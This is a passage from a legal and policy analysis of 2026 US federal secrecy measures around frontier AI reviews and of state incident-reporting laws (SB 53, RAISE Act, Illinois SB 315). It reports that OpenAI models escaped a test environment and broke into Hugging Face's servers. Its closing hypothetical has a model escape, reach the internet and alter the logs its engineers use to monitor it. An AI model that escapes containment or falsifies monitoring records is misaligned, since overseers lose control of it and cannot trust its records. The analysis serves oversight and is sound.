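| Homeland Security, voluntarily | Secret | Secret, if federal officials share one | Anonymous warnings, and facts from the developer, the hospital or witnesses |
| The state, under its law | None | State law decides, except perhaps for technical details | Whatever state law releases, plus facts from the same outside sources |
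| Both | Secret | State law decides for the copy the developer sent directly | The same as for a report to the state alone, plus any federal warning |

State officials who receive the report from both the developer and Homeland Security need to keep the two copies separate and record the source of each. Otherwise they may disclose the federal copy, which they must protect, or withhold the developer's copy when they could have released it. A developer could also give Homeland Security the full account and the state only a summary. The state would then have to demand the missing facts from the developer, because federal restrictions would apply to a copy obtained from Homeland Security.

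A similar problem could arise under the 2022 law if a state let developers satisfy its reporting duty by filing with CISA. The state could then use those reports to regulate developers but could not release them under its records law. This would reduce developers' paperwork, but the public would lose any right it had to see the reports they would otherwise have filed with the state.

### GOLD EAGLE and a law that keeps expiring

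On July 14, 2026, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that relies on frontier models. It was already operating by then. Its job is to coordinate the discovery, checking and repair of flaws across US critical infrastructure, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security, and that providers of open-source software take part.

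There is good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is repaired. Models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and an attacker who learned of one early could use it against every hospital running the same software. Secrecy is much harder to justify after the repair, but the 2015 Act sets no date on which agencies may release an indicator, so the public must rely on the software's maker, who remains free to describe the flaw and often does.

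Very little is public about how GOLD EAGLE works. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records on the program and on federal review of frontier models. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the White House has not disclosed the participating companies, their terms or the program's statutory basis. Most of that information would not be a threat indicator, and neither would the number of flaws the clearinghouse has received or the average time companies take to repair them. A reporter therefore has a much better chance of getting totals than records of a particular flaw, though officials could try other exemptions.

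Under the U.S. Code, companies normally send threat indicators electronically through Homeland Security. The President can designate another agency to receive them, except the Pentagon, but must explain the choice to Congress at least 30 days beforehand. If companies submit flaws to the Treasury without such a designation or some arrangement with Homeland Security, they may not have all the legal protection they expect.

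GOLD EAGLE also relies on the 2015 Act, which protects companies that share information. A senior official quoted by Protect Democracy said at the launch that without the Act's renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Act does not itself authorize a clearinghouse, so GOLD EAGLE could continue after a lapse, but companies would have less reason to share information with it.

Congress originally gave the Act ten years. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). ("CISA 2015" is the lawyers' name for the Act, not the agency.) It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. President Trump signed the next renewal on February 3, and it applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015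 Through September*. A stopgap measure then moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. On December 8, House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend it again, as Matishak reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). Both parties support a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked one. Roll Call reports that he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He loses the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. His expected successor, Maggie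 Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

If the Act lapsed, a savings clause in the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019) would keep its protections for information that companies had already shared. New submissions would lose the Act's protections against FOIA disclosure, lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory use, which Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists. Agencies could still try to withhold them as confidential business information. If the lapse came during a war, the simplest substitute would be for companies to report flaws to Homeland Security under the 2002 Act, which has no expiry date. That would restore the secrecy but not the antitrust protection, so companies might tell the government about a flaw but hesitate to tell each other.

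## How the US government made frontier AI reviews secret in 2026

Infrastructure law mostly protects information that companies give the government. In 2026 the Trump administration also hid much of the government's own work on frontier models, including how it tests them and which companies get them early. Officials did this through an executive order, an instruction to a testing agency, a letter under the export rules and private requests to developers. There was no declared war, and officials did not use the Atomic Energy Act or a patent secrecy order.

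### What the June order made secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for early access.

The "classified benchmarking process" is a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and other officials. The order applies the word "classified" only to the testing process, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. Officials share it with developers and researchers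 "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell on its own whether its next model is covered.

Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The order does not classify this framework.

The order's 30 days count back from the day the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. An unsigned draft would have allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer could give it to officials on March 1 and to partners on March 31, then wait until summer to release it to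 the public.

Government access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements", among others. The nondisclosure rules seem meant to stop officials from leaking a company's unreleased model. They may also stop the company from publishing what government testers found, but that depends on the text of the framework, which the White House has not made public.

The order's statement that it does not create mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models. The statement does not change the government's other powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

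### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the web page about the new agreements that month without explanation.

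A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

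No law appears to have required CAISI to publish its evaluations, so its superiors could tell it to stop without classifying anything. Outsiders have no obvious way to challenge that instruction in court, but a reporter can still request a finished evaluation under FOIA. If the evaluation covers an American developer's unreleased model, CAISI would probably refuse because the company supplied the information in confidence. That reason wouldn't apply to a Chinese model that anyone can download, so evaluations of those models would be the hardest to withhold unless officials classified them.

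Those were also the evaluations that Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, most wanted back. On June 30 his office released his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them, and argued that outside researchers build on published findings. He called the NSA's expertise "critical" and did not object to its role, asking only that CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible".

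Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is less clear. It lets the director decide what counts as a covered model, but seems to leave sharing to the whole group of agencies. If Budd is right, the official with the most reason to keep the assessments secret controls who outside the government sees them.

The pause has outlasted its original reason. The 60 days ended on August 1, and the White House said it had finished the framework on time. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center still wasn't publishing and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

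The center has had an unstable year. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

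In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some agencies have yet to make the change, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Anyone requesting the center's records should probably use both names.

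Control of CAISI is moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned in October to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for records on the review, notes that both men's offices are agencies under FOIA, so the move alone would not put CAISI's records out of the public's reach. But staff who advise the White House can more easily claim that a document is a confidential communication with the President.

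### The letter that shut off two models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department demanded that Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) puts the deadline at ninety minutes. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone.

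The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department normally publishes its rules on which goods and technologies need an export license, but it can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs one. The government did not publish this letter, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls a "secret letter". The public learned of it from Anthropic's announcement the same day, and could read it four days later because Bloomberg obtained a copy. An unnamed US official confirmed only that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

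It is not clear whether export law covers this situation. The Harvard Law Review essay raises the question of whether a company "exports" anything when a model answers a question typed by a person abroad. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Anthropic's account of the letter cited only "national security authorities". Anthropic suggested that the order stemmed from a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statute to set out the process.

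The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again that day. Some trusted partners had already regained access to Mythos 5. The government has not released their names.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the letter stopped Anthropic from discussing it or the models. The export rules also exempt information that is freely available to the public, so such a letter is a poor way to block a safety report. But the letter did block access to the models, and while they were off, no outside researcher could check Anthropic's statements about them. If Anthropic had restored service for Americans alone, foreign testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, would still have needed a license. Any license application would also have been secret, because the export-control law of 2018 exempts applications from FOIA.

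In a war, the Commerce Department could send such letters to every frontier developer in an afternoon. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials resort to emergency export controls and private pressure because the country has no trusted, standard process for evaluating a model's risks and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds. That seems a fair explanation for what happened in June, before the framework existed.

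OpenAI's case involved even less paperwork. Protect Democracy, citing a CNBC report, says that in late June OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. There was no public order, so reporters have no directive to ask for, and customers who were shut out have no government decision to challenge. An agreed request preserves secrecy better than a letter does, but only as long as the developer cooperates.

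### A finished framework that stayed private

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. An unnamed official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House was going to "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with company staff at the White House, and companies that were not invited learned nothing.

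What the public knows of the contents comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is one with closed weights, the most advanced capabilities and risks to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two. On this account it is also broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs everyone who opens it, and employees have limited access. (Protect Democracy takes this to mean the company's own employees. If so, the company's safety staff might have trouble continuing their own tests during those weeks.)

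The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and test. Its secrecy applies to closed models, where it harms the public most because outsiders depend on the developer and the government for information.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That avoids wasting effort on versions that will change, but the review may miss dangerous behavior that appears earlier. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

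In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A lawsuit was already under way.

### The public-records case

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that had written to Anthropic. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It also asks for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, with all records due within the 20 working days that the law allows. Protect Democracy later told the court that it was not seeking the classified tests or the threshold.

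The group also asked the agencies to expedite its requests, which FOIA allows if a group's main business is informing the public and the matter is urgent. Cairncross's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office told the group to submit its request another way. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not acknowledged their requests within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite them.

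On September 1 the group sued in the federal trial court in Washington and asked the judge to make the agencies finish processing its records request by September 30. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so several models would already have gone through the review by the time records arrived on the usual timetable. By September 15 the two sides had agreed on a narrower list of records.

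The government answered by letter on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and notes that it came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter. It also goes through the accompanying Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the agency's grounds for withholding it. Protect Democracy has posted the letter and the index.

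| Records withheld | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final text, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal advice) |
| A draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |

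The index lists no records on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the group had asked for them. The government identified only the draft order as a record of the legal authority behind both programs. That draft was written nine days before Trump signed the final order, and the government withheld it as legal advice and deliberation. The public still doesn't know which law the government thinks authorizes the programs. The email dates show that officials were clearing partners by June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, which fits Protect Democracy's account of OpenAI's limited release.

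Exemption 1 is the government's most important claim and the hardest to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. It covers only properly classified records, and the framework was already complete when the official called it unclassified. The official may have been mistaken or imprecise, or someone may have classified the document after Protect Democracy requested it, as the rules allow. Perhaps only part of it is classified, such as a passage that reveals the threshold. In that case the government would have to release the rest, but it told the group that it could not separate out a single releasable line.

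The letter does little to show which of these explanations is right. In it, the government warned that release "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", but that wording matches none of the three classification levels. A judge could fairly ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

If the framework was already classified at the August 4 meeting, everyone who saw it there should have had a security clearance. If officials classified it afterwards, they would have to explain how publishing a document they had already discussed with several companies could cause harm. They would answer that telling a few American firms something in confidence is very different from telling China. Judges usually defer on such questions and would probably accept that answer.

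For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This looks like its weakest argument, because the Act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share, and the government wrote the framework's procedures itself. A list of approved customers also doesn't describe an attack or a defense against one. If some paragraphs repeated a security measure that a developer had shared, the Act would cover only those paragraphs, not all seven pages.

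The government's other grounds for withholding the records vary in strength. Exemption 5 should protect the draft order, which officials wrote while deciding what to do. It is a poor fit for the final framework, which officials had already taken to outside companies. However, the government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover finished documents. Exemption 4 is a good argument for withholding the partners' names. According to the index, the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and most companies keep such lists private.

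The government will probably be able to keep the draft order and most of the names secret. Whether the framework is released will likely depend on Exemption 1, and therefore on how closely the judge examines the conflict with the August remark. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The administration has rarely explained its secrecy in detail, but there are good reasons for some of it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) points out that advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. A realistic test of those abilities may contain real attacks, so publishing the test would help attackers. It would also let developers train their models to pass, and a developer who knew the threshold could aim just below it. Trump also said one aim of the order was to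 protect American inventions from theft. A White House spokeswoman, quoted by IAPP, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security".

Some of the secrecy also benefits developers. Companies voluntarily hand over unreleased models worth billions of dollars, and they may stop if their plans leak. Hackers could also use a published list of trusted partners to choose targets if they wanted to steal a model that the public couldn't get. The law professor Théodore Christakis acknowledges that, in the case of the June letter, the government may have had a legitimate security concern, but says its response may have been misguided or disproportionate (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). Some people who follow CAISI told the Associated Press that moving closer to the President could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

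Protect Democracy replies that secret rules prevent the usual checks. Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and a company left out of early access can't find out why. The group has some grounds for suspecting favoritism. Earlier in 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls such treatment retaliation. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the June letter was retaliation or a response to a real flaw.

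The group also compares the government with the industry it reviews. About six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page account of what had gone wrong. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. The comparison weakens the idea that detailed safety information about frontier models is too dangerous to publish, though it is imperfect because OpenAI was describing an attack that was over, while the NSA needs tests it can reuse.

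Most of the government's reasons support keeping the content of the tests and the names of the partners secret. They are much less persuasive for withholding seven pages on how a review works, or the legal authority behind it, and they don't explain why CAISI should stop reporting on Chinese models that are already public. A judge or legislator can accept secrecy for the tests without accepting the other restrictions.

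### What developers can still say

Under the order, a developer can still publish its own findings, even if the NSA has found the same thing in a classified test. But once the NSA shares its result with the developer, staff with clearances are not allowed to repeat it, and the company's lawyers may worry that a similar figure in the public safety report will look like a leak. The developer is safest if it dates and records its own tests before it sees the government's results.

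Contract work narrows that freedom, and NSPM-11, the June memorandum on deeper partnerships that DiMolfetta reported on, would lead to more contract work. The company's clearances and contracts depend on keeping any classified results secret. A developer whose safety team does both government and independent work would have to keep the two apart, perhaps with different staff and computers, or it may no longer be able to say which results are its own.

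Informal pressure is harder to plan for. A company that has seen Anthropic lose two models for 18 days has a strong reason to agree when an official asks it to hold back a report, and in a war it would also have a patriotic reason. But a request can't excuse a developer from a legal duty to publish or to report an incident, and a developer that wants to refuse can point to that duty.

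## Which state disclosure and incident-reporting duties would survive

Three state laws require frontier AI developers to disclose information and report incidents. Most of these duties would survive a war, except where a valid federal rule makes a fact secret. Developers would still report incidents to state officials, but the public would not see the reports because all three states already exempt them from their public-records laws.

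### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

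The three laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). The heavier duties, and the fines in the table, apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | In force | January 2027 | January 2028 |
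| Report on each new model | In force | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
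| Redaction of published documents for national security or to obey federal law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| How long the developer keeps the unredacted text | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, but audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years |
| Can the public request incident reports? | No | No | No |
| Exception for federal contracts | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

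Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no later date for the model report or the incident report, so both duties seem to start when the Act takes effect in January 2027.

The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside testers, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The developer must also follow the framework, so breaking a promise in it is itself a violation.

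A model report is due when the developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Lending a model to officials purely for evaluation doesn't count. Giving it to the trusted partners in the 2026 federal review probably does, if they use it in their own work. If a wartime government persuaded a developer to keep a model in-house, no report would ever be due, so the public would lose that document even if nothing were redacted.

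State officials would still learn something about such a model, because large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All three states define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The public can't request these summaries either.

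### What a developer may leave out

The three redaction clauses are nearly identical. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer initially decides what to remove, and no official has to approve that decision.

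The redaction clauses apply only to documents that the developer publishes. None of the three laws lets a developer redact an incident report or a quarterly summary to state officials. The record-keeping rule covers the original text of redacted passages, but not the computer logs behind an incident report. Its five-year retention period may also be too short for a long war, since a developer that redacts a passage in April 2027 can discard the original in April 2032.

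All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore omit information from a wartime safety report, but it can't replace that information with false reassurances.

The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much that would matter in a war. It covers four kinds of event:

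- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

If an enemy stole the weights of the country's best model but nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so if a lawful military operation using a model caused a disaster, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk. That argument would be weaker if the model had escaped control and killed someone, because the duty to report that kind of incident doesn't depend on the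 definition of catastrophic risk.

### When federal secrecy conflicts with a state duty

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 contains a clause to that effect, and the other two laws would be overridden even without one. But federal law overrides only the conflicting part, so if a developer can obey both governments by leaving two paragraphs out of a disclosure, it still has to publish the rest.

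The federal measure also needs the force of law to override a state duty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not oblige Texas courts to reconsider a murder case, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A telephone call from an agency has even less legal force than such a memorandum.

The closest precedent for a dispute over AI reports concerns telephone records. In 2006, after newspapers reported that phone companies had given the NSA records of Americans' calls, officials in Maine, New Jersey, Connecticut, Vermont and Missouri demanded information from the companies. The federal government sued to stop all five inquiries, arguing that the answers would expose secrets. A judge in Maine temporarily blocked that state's proceeding against Verizon. A judge in San Francisco, handling the cases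 together, then refused to rule that the Constitution barred the inquiries outright. Congress settled the dispute in 2008 with a statute that forbids states to investigate companies' alleged help to intelligence agencies or demand information about it. The San Francisco judge ruled for the federal government the next year.

A federal agency that tried to block state AI reporting without a new statute would have an uncertain case, especially if the state required only a date and a short description of each incident. The agency would probably win if Congress passed a statute that clearly barred such reporting. Legislators who want the state duties to last have reason to check any wartime AI bill for a clause of this kind, because even a short one could end all of them.

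California has also given the federal government an easier way around its law. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This exception applies even if the information is unclassified and no federal statute forbids its release. An agency and a developer that both wanted to avoid disclosure could therefore write a conflicting term into their contract. A court might refuse to honor a term signed after an accident to avoid reporting it, but the clause contains no such limit. New York and Illinois have no similar exception, so a developer there would have to show that some federal law supported the contract term.

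All three states also let a developer comply with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if state officials have designated the federal rule as at least as strict. This option could matter more in the long run. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to the state. If California designated such a rule and the federal government later made the reports secret, California's officials might receive nothing until they revoked the designation. New York avoids this problem because New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers that follow the federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time. Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate independent audits, which makes it hard for any federal rule to qualify.

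The table applies these rules to each federal measure. "Survives redacted" means the duty still applies to everything the federal measure does not make secret.

| Federal measure | Framework | Model report | Incident report | Illinois audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of government information that the developer holds | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives redacted |
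| Restricted Data | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives redacted |
| Patent secrecy order | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Usually survives | Survives redacted | Survives redacted |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 2026 review of frontier models | Survives | Survives redacted | Survives | Survives redacted | Survives redacted |
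| Secrecy term in a federal contract, with nothing classified | Falls in California, survives elsewhere | Falls in California, survives elsewhere | Falls in California, survives elsewhere | Survives | Falls in California, survives in Illinois |
| Informal request | Survives redacted | Survives redacted | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| New statute that overrides state AI duties | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

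California law lets a contract term override a duty only to the extent that the two strictly conflict. For whistleblowers, "survives redacted" means that an employee can give state officials unclassified facts but not classified ones. The duty to report incidents usually survives a patent secrecy order because a developer can describe what went wrong without explaining how an invention works.

The state laws allow a developer to redact published documents to protect national security, so an informal request can lead to redactions. The developer could cite the request as evidence that a redaction was "necessary", although a state attorney general could dispute that. The developer could not use the same argument to withhold an incident report.

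### What a state official can check

A state official without a security clearance can still check whether a document exists. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can compare a developer's promises with its publications, and this check would work just as well in a war.

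A regulator can also check a claim that a passage is secret without reading the passage. The presidential order on classification requires each classified document to show who classified it, which agency they work for and when the secrecy ends. The regulator could ask the developer for the name and date of the legal instrument requiring secrecy and the agency that issued it, then ask that agency to confirm these details, which are often unclassified. If nobody can name an instrument, the developer has probably received only a request.

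Checking the substance is much harder. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act, excerpted on the legal site Counsel Stack, would have given New York officials access to a developer's safety protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The developer could have withheld trade secrets from the public but not from the state. It would also have had to keep detailed records of its tests until five years after it withdrew the model. Neither rule appears in the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Officials now have no express right to see redacted text, although the new office can write further reporting rules.

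Illinois gives that access to a private auditor instead. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes. The state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, even if the Attorney General asks for more. The auditor could report that the developer's redactions were excessive, but the developer could redact that finding before the state sees it. The auditor would need a clearance and the federal agency's approval to see anything classified.

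According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of the California bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. The law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies sponsor state officials for security clearances, usually at the Secret level, and governors can receive classified information without a background investigation. But the federal government still decides whether an official needs to know a particular fact. A regulator who was given classified information could not quote it in a lawsuit or explain it to uncleared colleagues. The information might convince the regulator that a developer was telling the truth, but it would be little help in proving that a developer's statement was false.

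The states have also only begun to hire. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

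### A model escapes in April 2027

Suppose a large developer with offices in San Francisco and New York is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills for the NSA under a classified contract. At 9 a.m. on Monday, April 5, 2027, engineers discover that the model has left its test environment and reached the internet. It has also altered the logs they use to monitor it. Nobody is hurt. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, where some of the developer's staff run this model.

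SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The escape alone would not trigger a report. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law.

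In the example, the altered logs could make the incident reportable because the model deceived its developer during a test of hacking, not a test designed to elicit deception. The developer must still decide whether the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that it does not, but the example assumes that this developer accepts that it does.

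The deadlines are then 9 a.m. on Thursday, April 8, in New York and Illinois, and Tuesday, April 20, in California. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so if the engineers had found the altered logs only on Tuesday afternoon, those two deadlines would have moved to Friday afternoon. If the model had put lives in immediate danger, the developer would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority, and that deadline would have passed before any federal instruction arrived.

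At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, April 7, at hour 48, the NSA tells the developer that the test results, how the model got out and the software flaw it used are classified. The classification binds the developer because the developer ran the test for the government.

The developer can still report the incident. All three states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. The developer could write that an unreleased model left a test environment on April 5 and altered monitoring records, that nobody was hurt, and that federal law prevents it from giving further details. It should send this text to the NSA on Wednesday, ask whether any of it is classified, and keep the reply. It should file the report with the New York office, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois Attorney General by Thursday morning.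 It can send the same text to California at the same time or wait until April 20.

The NSA might reply that the test's existence is classified. If it is, federal law overrides the duty to describe the event, and the developer may be able to file only a notice that it is withholding a report, or not even that if the notice would reveal the secret. In California, the contract could have the same effect without classification if it barred the developer from disclosing anything about the work.

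Even if the developer had filed on Monday, before the instruction arrived, disclosing the results would have been unlawful if they were already classified under the contract. The short description is safer whenever the developer files.

A developer that files nothing risks a fine of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total. It could also be fined for a misleading report. A valid federal instruction would be a defense, but only for the facts it covers. But if employees disclose classified information, they risk prison, and the company could lose its clearances and contracts. Most lawyers would therefore tell the developer to risk reporting too little to the states rather than too much.

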